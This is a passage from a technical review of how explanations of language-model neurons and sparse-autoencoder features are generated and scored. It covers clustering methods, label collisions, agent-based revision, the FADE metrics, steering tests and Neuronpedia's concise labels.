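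| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-description method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On neurons, the best PRISM description scores far higher than descriptions from other methods. Part of that lead comes from taking the highest of five scores, and the average PRISM description scores no better than a single description from another method. Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters raises the best score but lowers the average, as coherent patterns get split up.

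PRISM loses its lead on SAE features. On Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, even the best of PRISM's five descriptions scores below all three of the single-description methods tested, though the margins of error overlap. SAEs are supposed to separate meanings already, so their features may have fewer meanings for PRISM to find. The clustering may also be at fault, because it groups whole excerpts by subject, while many SAE features respond to a word or a short phrase. For a feature that fires on "plus", the clusters might be about construction and interviews, and descriptions of those subjects wouldn't help explain the feature.

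*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds revision to this approach. It breaks a neuron's activations into small units of meaning, clusters the units, and then rewrites each cluster's explanation in response to the neuron's activations. These explanations matched the activations significantly better than explanations written in one pass. Because the tests were on neurons, PRISM's results are a reason not to assume the same gain for SAE features.

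### One label for many features

An explanation may be accurate for its feature and still fail to identify it, because it fits other features just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann used data from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues traced which features contribute to particular model behaviours and labelled many of them by hand. McCann found only 235 different labels among 722 labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small open model, and 593 of the features (82%) share their label with at least one other.

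| Label | Features | Locations in the model |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

A location is a combination of a layer and a component, such as the attention output of one layer. McCann's summary describes the 18 locations of "plural nouns" as 18 layers, which overstates how many layers the label appears in.

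McCann's total of 722 features also doesn't match the source counts. The paper lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which should leave 746. Its other counts all fit 722, so the source counts may be wrong, or McCann may have excluded some features without reporting it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, because even if 24 features are missing and each has its own label, 79% of the features still share a label.

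McCann measures the loss in bits. To single out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, and a label used for n features leaves log₂ n bits unresolved. The information that the labels provide is therefore

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

where n_a is the number of features with label a. With four features, two of which have the same label, identification takes 2 bits, the labels leave ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits unresolved on average, and I is 1.5. For the 722 features, the labels resolve 6.65 of 9.50 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of them, about a third, while more than half of the labels apply to only one feature.

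If a model keeps track of plural nouns through many layers, the SAE for each layer may well have its own feature for them, and giving these features the same label is accurate and useful. A reader who knows which layer each feature comes from can tell them apart without different labels. McCann's calculation doesn't account for this, because it pools every layer of both models. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers.

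Differences in layer don't fully explain why so many features share a label. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 locations, about 5.6 per location, so many of them must come from the same SAE. All ten features labelled "she" are in one location. Some of the notes with the labels describe how the features differ. One "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, another in scientific text, and a third predicts "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a qualification in the note, such as "mostly" or "except", that the label leaves out.

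The sample is also unusual because Marks and colleagues labelled features that contribute to particular behaviours. Judging by the most common labels, many of those behaviours involved grammatical number and gender. Fewer features in a random sample would concern plural nouns.

McCann expects language models to give different features the same label at least as often as the human experts did, because the models see less evidence and get less time per feature. This is plausible but untested, though GPT-4o mini did describe two features as "references to the city of San Francisco". But machine explanations are often much longer than the human labels, which average only three words, so they are less likely to match word for word.

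An exact match is a poor measure. McCann counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three different labels, although they seem to mean the same thing. Together they cover 41 features.

### Scoring whether an explanation tells features apart

McCann also argues that detection can't reveal shared labels, because two features that fire on exactly the same test texts and have the same explanation must get the same score. This is true by definition, but it applies only to features that the test texts can't distinguish. If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in biology, the explanation "plural nouns" wrongly predicts that each will fire on many other texts. This can lower the detection score, especially when the test includes near misses. McCann expects features with the same label to fire on much the same texts,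 but did not measure their activations.

The proposed remedy, the discrimination score, tests an explanation against the texts of similar features:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big]$$

E is the explanation of feature f, and g is each of the k features most similar to f. J is a judge model's estimate of how likely the explained feature is to fire on a text. The text t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.

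McCann finds the neighbours using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. If 100 texts activate f, 80 activate g, and 60 activate both, the similarity is 60/120, or 0.5. That leaves 40 texts that activate only f for t⁺ and 20 that activate only g for t⁻.

Suppose f is the algebra feature and g the biology one. "The roots of both equations are real" could serve as t⁺, and "Most enzymes slow down in the cold" as t⁻. Given the explanation "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should rate the first sentence higher. Given "plural nouns", neither sentence fits better, and McCann puts the expected score at about 0.5. This holds only if ties count as half. The formula as written counts a tie as 0, so a judge that rated both sentences equally would produce a score of 0.

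The score is the average over the neighbours. If the judge orders all four pairs correctly for one neighbour and two of four for another, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each and estimates that this costs 32 times as much as a detection score. That seems too high, because 32 pairs contain 64 texts, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per feature for detection. If two features fire together almost everywhere, the problem is harder, because the few texts on which they differ may be noise, and no explanation could then score well.

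McCann's second proposal, which needs no judge, divides the detection score by the number of features that have the same explanation. If 101 features were labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. But this penalises labels shared across layers as heavily as other shared labels, and a small change in wording could avoid the penalty. "Nouns in the plural" would keep the full 0.95 if no other feature had that exact wording.

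McCann ran neither method on real explanations, so it isn't yet known how much they would change the ranking of explanations.

### Agents that test and revise explanations

Near misses and neighbouring features can show that an explanation is too broad, but they don't provide a better one. Several groups now use an agent that both runs experiments on the feature and revises the explanation based on the results. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes several explanations of each feature and designs a targeted test for each explanation.

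Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a similar system called InterpAgent. One part of it finds features that match a request, such as "find features selective for Spanish text", and another explains them. The explaining part works in a loop:

1. It starts with one or more hypotheses, for instance an explanation written from the strongest activating texts.
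2. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not.
3. It runs them through the model and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, embedding similarity and the size of the difference in activation.
4. It ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks.
5. It looks at the measures on which a hypothesis did worst and proposes revisions.

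The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the ranking is stable and no new counterexamples turn up. If hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic.

In one example, the first explanation of a feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, all the top hypotheses mentioned informal French, which the first explanation had missed, but they also still mentioned technology and troubleshooting. A test with informal French about other subjects would help show whether the feature depends on that subject or the agent just kept it from the first explanation.

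Revision can also make an explanation stranger. For one feature that it marked as polysemantic, the agent changed "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" to "Pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology". The first version ranked higher than any of its revisions.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared one-shot explanations with the agent's revisions for Gemma 2 features. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure comes from only 60 features.

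These figures are weaker evidence that revision helps than they seem, because up to four revisions are ranked against a single original. If all five were equally good and their ranks were independent, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. If the four revisions were near copies of each other, the chance figure would be closer to 50%. The true figure is probably between the two, so GPT-4o mini's result may show no improvement. Each hypothesis is also tested on texts written for it, so some may rank higher because their tests were easier. Individual cases such as the French feature are better evidence that revision can work.

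### When careful explanations score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a second test of an agent in a post on the forum LessWrong about a project from late 2025. They first examined Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source program for writing and scoring explanations. They read its explanations of 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones used 89 words to list days and times, for a pattern that Parkhamchuk and Payne could describe in 14.

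They then built an agent with a tool for each kind of fault. It could test a feature on near misses, such as sentences about music videos for a feature that seemed to be about "video" but turned out to concern recorded evidence. It could also steer the model, look up the tokens a feature promotes, and score its own drafts. For comparison, interpretability researchers wrote explanations by hand with Neuronpedia's tools. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, on the 27 features that all three explained.

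| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent did no better than Delphi and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which would be at least $390,000 for a million features. The experts did much worse than both. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores. They argue that many features have no clean pattern, so no single sentence can predict all their activations. The best scores do vary with the feature, averaging 91.6% for features on which one token accounts for at least half of the total activation and 76.7% for those on which no token accounts for as much as a tenth, though each group had only five features.

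A ceiling on the scores would explain why the agent and Delphi scored about the same, but not why the experts scored so much lower. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a more likely cause of that gap. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", scored 59%. The additions should have made little difference, because any text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, and the added phrases are too rare in random text to cause many false positives. The scorer seems to have applied the expert's explanation poorly because it had several parts.

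The embedding scores support this reading, because that test doesn't require a model to apply the explanation as a rule, and the experts scored less than two points lower on it. Part of the gap may also come from what the experts chose to describe. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. If the feature does anticipate the next token, detection was not a suitable way to test the expert's explanation.

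The experts' explanations weren't necessarily better overall, since they were written to meet five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had set, and no independent readers compared them with the others. But the result casts doubt on using detection and fuzzing scores as a goal for revision. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. The agent rarely used steering, which couldn't raise the score. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times, trying to gain two more percentage points, without running another experiment. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the explanation with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent.

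Sometimes an explanation is too broad because the feature itself is flawed, and no revision can fix that. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that split mathematical vocabulary between them with no discernible rule. "Mathematics" is too broad for either, but no narrower concept fits. The paper calls this incoherent splitting and counts it as a fault of the SAE, along with features that fire on texts with nothing in common. Faults of the explainer include missed context, where the explanation leaves out a subject or tone that the activating texts share, as the first explanation of the French feature did.

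Kim and colleagues built a visual tool to help researchers tell these cases apart. It shows explanations from three language models alongside three kinds of score and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. A person classifies a small sample of features, and a program extends the classification to the rest. Three experts tried it on an SAE with 16,384 features.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the three explainers may share a bias, so they add the scores and a human judge. A shared bias can make explanations too broad, because three explainers that are given only activating texts can all describe the subject correctly but miss where the feature stops firing.

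## Testing an explanation on new text and by steering

Detection and fuzzing rely on existing texts, so they can miss mistakes those texts don't reveal. Two other kinds of test avoid this problem. In one, a language model writes new texts from the explanation alone, and researchers measure whether the feature fires on them. In the other, researchers raise or lower the feature's activation while the model being studied runs, and check whether its output changes as the explanation suggests.

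### New text from the explanation

An early test on new text showed that a high simulation score can be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. Precision was the share of these words and phrases that activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged how much of it fitted the explanation.

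Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, supposedly for "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. However, all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

The paper uses an invented neuron to show how this can happen. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Simulation used five strongly activating texts and five random ones, so the mistake could show up only if a random text contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. When a model writes texts from the explanation, about half of them should mention 2001, and the neuron won't fire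 on those.

SAE explanations have the same weakness. Han and colleagues scored explanations both on new text and on how well they predicted activations in held-out text. They compared Neuronpedia's method with SAGE, their agent that tests and revises explanations, using GPT-5 for both. The table shows the results for ten features per model at layer 23.

| Model | Neuronpedia: new text | Neuronpedia: prediction | SAGE: new text | SAGE: prediction |
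|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

SAGE writes and tests new texts while it revises its explanations, so they should do better on new text. The more striking result is that the Neuronpedia explanations did so badly there when their prediction scores were close to SAGE's. One of them, for a feature of Qwen3-4B, was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". But the feature responds to the ending of "can't", and it didn't fire when SAGE tried sentences with "won't" and "don't".

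The result also depends on how the writing model interprets the explanation. More than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations contain the vague phrase "related to". Given an explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items", one model might write about mozzarella and another about lasagne, and the wording is too loose to determine which text is a fair test.

Generated text is also likely to be cleaner than real text. A model asked to express a concept will tend to write obvious examples, while a corpus also contains passing mentions, mixed topics and typos. Strong activations on generated text therefore show that the feature responds to what the explanation describes, but not that the explanation covers the weak activations. They also don't show what else activates the feature, and the training reward for He and colleagues' SAEExplainer has the same weakness.

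### When the feature is unreliable

If the new texts fail to activate a feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some of the texts it seems to be about. To separate these cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generate texts without using the explanation. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and have it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the prompt lowered this share, apparently because some explanations were too general.

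They tested an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most of the features had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. To check whether the generated texts were at fault, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that did activate it. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

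One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the SAE has a narrower feature for algebra, and using one feature instead of two keeps activations sparse. An accurate explanation of the broader feature would have to list such exceptions.

Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on shortened excerpts. In the million-feature SAE, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed both filters, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features or those that need a long context.

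Running both tests on the same feature can show whether the problem is the explanation or the feature. If the feature fires on texts modelled on its excerpts but not on texts written from its explanation, the explanation is probably the problem. If it fires on neither, the feature is more likely to be unreliable.

### The four measures in FADE

A single score can't distinguish all the ways an explanation can fail to match a feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores, for clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. It treats a concept as either present in a text or absent, and assumes the concept is rare in ordinary text.

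Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough to produce activating text. GPT-4o mini receives 15 requests for texts that express the concept in varied styles and lengths. For comparison, the researchers use ordinary sentences from the Pile. They don't ask the model for texts without the concept, because a model that is trying to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. The score is

$$G = \lvert 2P - 1 \rvert$$

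where P is the share of pairs, each with one generated and one ordinary text, in which the generated text has the higher activation. G is 1 if every generated text ranks above every ordinary one, and 0 if the two groups rank equally.

Ties matter because most SAE features have an activation of zero on most texts. Suppose a feature activates on none of the ordinary texts and on 60% of the generated ones. If ties count as half, P is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8, and the clarity is 0.6, the same as the share of generated texts that activate the feature. The published formula counts ties as zero. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a feature that never activated, since P would be 0.

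To measure responsiveness, the researchers take 500 real texts, 50 with the highest activations and 450 from across the rest of the range. GPT-4o mini rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and calculate G again, this time comparing the texts rated 2 with those rated 0.

Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether other texts also activate the feature strongly. It is the average precision,

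$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where r_j and p_j are the recall and precision if every text above activation threshold j counts as a match.

Suppose 20 texts express the concept and 400 don't. The feature also has a second meaning, and 20 of the 400 texts activate it more strongly than any of the concept texts do. The concept texts rank above the other 380, so P is 0.95 and responsiveness is 0.9. But the 20 strongest activations belong to the second meaning, so purity is only about 0.32.

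Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. For an SAE feature, the researchers multiply its highest observed activation by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50, and the model continues 50 ordinary texts by 30 tokens at each setting. GPT-4o mini rates the continuations. If R₀ is the share that express the concept when the feature is at zero, and R_max is the highest share at any setting, then

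$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

With R₀ = 0.04 and R_max = 0.28, this is 0.24/0.96 = 0.25. The test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers run it only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

The combination of scores suggests what is wrong:

| Scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The explanation is close but not precise enough. One example is "belt", for a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt". |
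| High clarity and responsiveness, low purity | The feature has several meanings, and the explanation covers only the main one. |
| Reduced clarity and purity | The feature responds to the word in the explanation, such as "each", but also to many unrelated words. |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The explanation is too broad. |

The first and last patterns suggest a problem with the explanation, and the middle two suggest a problem with the feature. But Puri and colleagues don't require a feature to have only one meaning, so an explanation that covered all of a feature's meanings could still have high purity. If only faithfulness is low, the explanation may describe the causes of the feature's activation well but not its effects, or the feature may have little effect on the output.

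### Results with FADE

Puri and colleagues scored several kinds of explanation for the features of an SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 features. They based their own explanations on texts that strongly activated each feature. Simpler methods listed either distinctive words from those texts or the feature's top ten output tokens.

| Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
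|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Top output tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The researchers had used FADE to improve their prompts, so we should expect some of their lead over Neuronpedia. The lists of output tokens had the highest faithfulness but the lowest clarity, which fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that such tokens describe a feature's effects better than what activates it. For a feature that fires on "into trouble" and promotes words like "troubles", the list of words scored higher on faithfulness, but the explanation that mentioned the phrase scored higher on clarity.

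When the SAE had 65,000 features instead of 16,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 for the researchers' explanations and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. The researchers suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, so a slightly inexact explanation is more likely to miss the concept. The lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger SAEs may also contribute to the drop.

Explanations of single neurons in the same layer had higher clarity than those of SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). This would be expected if neurons respond to more things and SAE features are narrower and harder to describe exactly. One SAE explanation, about the token "self" in object-oriented programming, scored 0.93 for responsiveness and 0.81 for purity. Its clarity was low because the feature fires on only some instances of "self", and the explanation doesn't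 specify which.

An explanation can get a high simulation score and still miss some of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an explanation listing names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" scored 0.77 on simulation and did well on clarity and responsiveness. Its purity was almost zero because the neuron also responds to the word "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code.

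Changes to the explainer's prompt made less difference. Raising the number of activating texts from 5 to 50 increased the clarity of SAE explanations from 0.56 to 0.60, and raising the number of worked examples from none to 20 increased it from 0.53 to 0.61. Unlike in Boggust and colleagues' comparison, listing activation values scored marginally higher than marking the tokens, but the listing prompt here kept the sentence whole and listed only the most relevant words after it.

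Responsiveness and purity still depend on the corpus. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences, which removed the line breaks, so a feature that fires on line breaks had no suitable text to fire on. Their explainer described the feature as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". The ratings are also imperfect. GPT-4o mini agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of texts without the concept and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of partial cases, which is a good reason to discard the partial cases.

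### Testing the effect on the output

To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activity, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes. They can also set the feature to zero, which is called ablation.

The 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons used a related method. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set the neurons under test to the values they would have had if the prompt had said "2000" instead of "2023". If those neurons represent the year, as their explanations suggest, the model should answer 2001. For several such tasks, the researchers chose groups of neurons by their explanations. In most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, except when the explanations were about numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger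 effect, so the model did contain neurons that mattered, but the explanations were a poor way to find them. Changing a single neuron was never enough to change the answer, which suggests that single neurons were also the wrong unit to explain.

For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which measures how easily a reader could recognise a feature's effect from the text it produces:

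$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid y') - \log p(z \mid y)\big]$$

Here z is the explanation, y is a normal continuation of a prompt, and y′ is a continuation with the feature amplified. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, is given a passage followed by a statement that the passage contains an "amplified amount" of something, and p is the probability it assigns to z as the missing words. If the log probability of z rises from −9 after y to −6 after y′, that pair contributes 3 to the average.

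The procedure for each feature has four steps:

1. Collect 40 passages that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Amplify the feature in ten of them, and show the explainer which next tokens gain the most probability. The explainer summarises what the feature promotes.
3. For the other 30, have the model write up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and up to eight without.
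4. Calculate S from these 30 pairs.

The steering strength has to be the same when comparing features. Strong enough steering can make the model produce the same words after every prompt, and that effect is easy to describe even for a meaningless direction. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. They adjust the amplification of each feature until the divergence reaches a chosen value, usually to within 10%.

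In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the explanations scored higher than the same explanations shuffled among the features, and features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random SAE. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that are hard to explain from their activating texts have effects that are easy to describe. One such feature makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those places are too varied to describe simply, and its detection score was only 0.6.

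This comparison uses two explanations of each feature, one written from its activating texts and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. It doesn't test whether an explanation of what activates a feature can also predict the feature's effects. The faithfulness metric in FADE does test this, and the low scores suggest that such explanations often can't.

### Why activations don't determine effects

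*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the tokens with its top 20 logits. Its output score is the rise in the probability of its best-ranked top token when the feature is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", with a small adjustment for rank.

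Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, input scores were high in the first half of the model, output scores were high in roughly the last third, and both were low in between. A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but with too much it just repeated "hair".

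Leaving out features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the average score for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 with all features to 0.55 with only those with output scores of at least 0.1. For layer 31, it rose from 0.39 to 0.47. The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports is relative to AxBench's original results for SAEs, which were lower than the unfiltered results here. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 for both layers.

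*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why activations are a poor guide to steering. Discovery scores rank features by how closely their activations are associated with a behaviour, for instance by correlation. Suppose two parts of the model's activity always have the same value, but only the second affects the output. The first correlates with the output just as well, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Guo, Li and Chen prove that, for a broad class of models, no amount of such observation can determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activity in a direction the observed texts don't cover.

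With access to the model, one can estimate the effect from gradients instead:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

H is the model's activity, Δ(H) is the planned change to it, and ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in H. Computing ∇F(H) takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

In GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation. For features that a discovery method had selected, the estimated effect of steering was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe implied. When they ablated features one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it uses only the last token's activations.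 It therefore predicts no change for features that fire only earlier in the prompt, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the discovery method ranked first hardly changes this probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues tested rankings rather than written explanations, but the same limit applies to an explanation written from activating texts because it is based on the same kind of evidence.

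The gradient estimate holds only for fairly small changes. It gave the right direction for nearly all features at their highest observed activation, but at five times that level it was off by more than half for most of them. FADE steers at up to 50 times the highest activation and doesn't check whether the resulting text makes sense, so repetitive text such as "hair hair hair" could count as evidence of faithfulness. FADE also misses features that suppress a concept, because its score counts only increases.

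*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt and are sometimes the opposite of those intended. Steering can also have side effects that a test for one concept won't detect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points to a case in which steering with SAE features made a model safer, as intended, but worse at unrelated tasks.

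## Shortening and rewording explanations for readers

Many readers see an explanation without its evidence, as a label in a diagram, a line in a list of search results, or a name in a company's report on a new model. By then, it has often been shortened or reworded. This can happen in the explainer's prompt, when a program cleans up the answer, when a person names features for a publication, or when several features share one name.

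If the explainer writes only a short explanation, readers have no fuller version to consult when the wording is ambiguous. Shortening a longer explanation afterwards keeps the fuller version, but the short version then has no score of its own.

### Neuronpedia's concise labels

In 2025, Neuronpedia began generating attribution graphs on demand. These diagrams trace how a model arrived at its next token, with features as the nodes. Readers hover over a node to see its feature's explanation, so long explanations are inconvenient. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Johnny Lin, 2025) introduced a method for writing shorter ones.

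Lin says earlier explanations are long because language models are trained to chat in full sentences. If the token that activates the feature most strongly in every excerpt is "story", older methods usually produce something like "tokens related to the word 'story'". The extra words make the explanation slower to read and take up space in a crowded interface.

Neuronpedia first tried changing the prompt of its older method, which came from Bills and colleagues. From May 2025, the prompt included instructions to answer concisely and avoid openings like "phrases related to". This only partly worked. Of 20 recent explanations on Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* page, five are single words, but one still begins "this neuron activates for".

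The new method does more to keep explanations short. Its prompt lists padding phrases to avoid and gives examples of concise answers, and a program then cleans up the explainer's output. On Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, 12 of 20 recent labels are single words, such as "bleed", "altogether" and "nanotechnology". The two pages list different features and mostly different explainers, so the comparison is rough. The clean-up doesn't catch everything. It left one label, from OpenAI's o3, as "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions", although only the last two words were meant for readers.

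Lin gives three examples of the improvement, all for features of Gemma 2 2B. These features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

| Feature | Older explanation | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, no. 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | cities |
| Layer 20, no. 14110 | citation numbers | say 8 |
| Layer 21, no. 11060 | 23 words of detail | sounds |

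The first two labels are better mainly because the explainer had more evidence. The new prompt includes the feature's top ten logits, which for the first feature were all cities. It also lists the tokens that came right after the strongest activations, which for the second feature were all "8". Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed this pattern with the older prompt. These examples therefore show little about whether shortening an explanation is harmless.

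The third is a better example of shortening. Lin calls the 23 words unnecessary and somewhat inaccurate, and removing a wrong detail improves the explanation. But a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether "sounds" means the word itself, the verb in "that sounds right", or descriptions of noises. Descriptions of noises seem most likely, because Neuronpedia's sample text for the feature mentions a "music sting" and a "metallic-twang".

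Padding phrases can also carry information. "The word 'story'" and "words related to stories" differ because only the second covers "plot" and "narrator". If the explainer or the clean-up program removes these openings, the two explanations become the same label.

A very short label can also cover only one aspect of the evidence. For feature 1 in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The sample text is from a scientific study and contains the word "non-consecutively". The first label seems to describe letters in that word, and the second the subject of the text. A reader who saw only the labels would have no reason to think they belong to the same feature.

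Lin concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it puts so much emphasis on brevity and often works from lists of tokens instead of their full context. The explainer is also given only 24 tokens around each strongest activation. Lin hadn't yet found a clear case of this problem, but he doesn't describe a systematic search or report any scores.

Neuronpedia ran the method on the transcoders for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Attribution graphs show the resulting labels by default for those layers.

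### Names chosen by hand and names for groups

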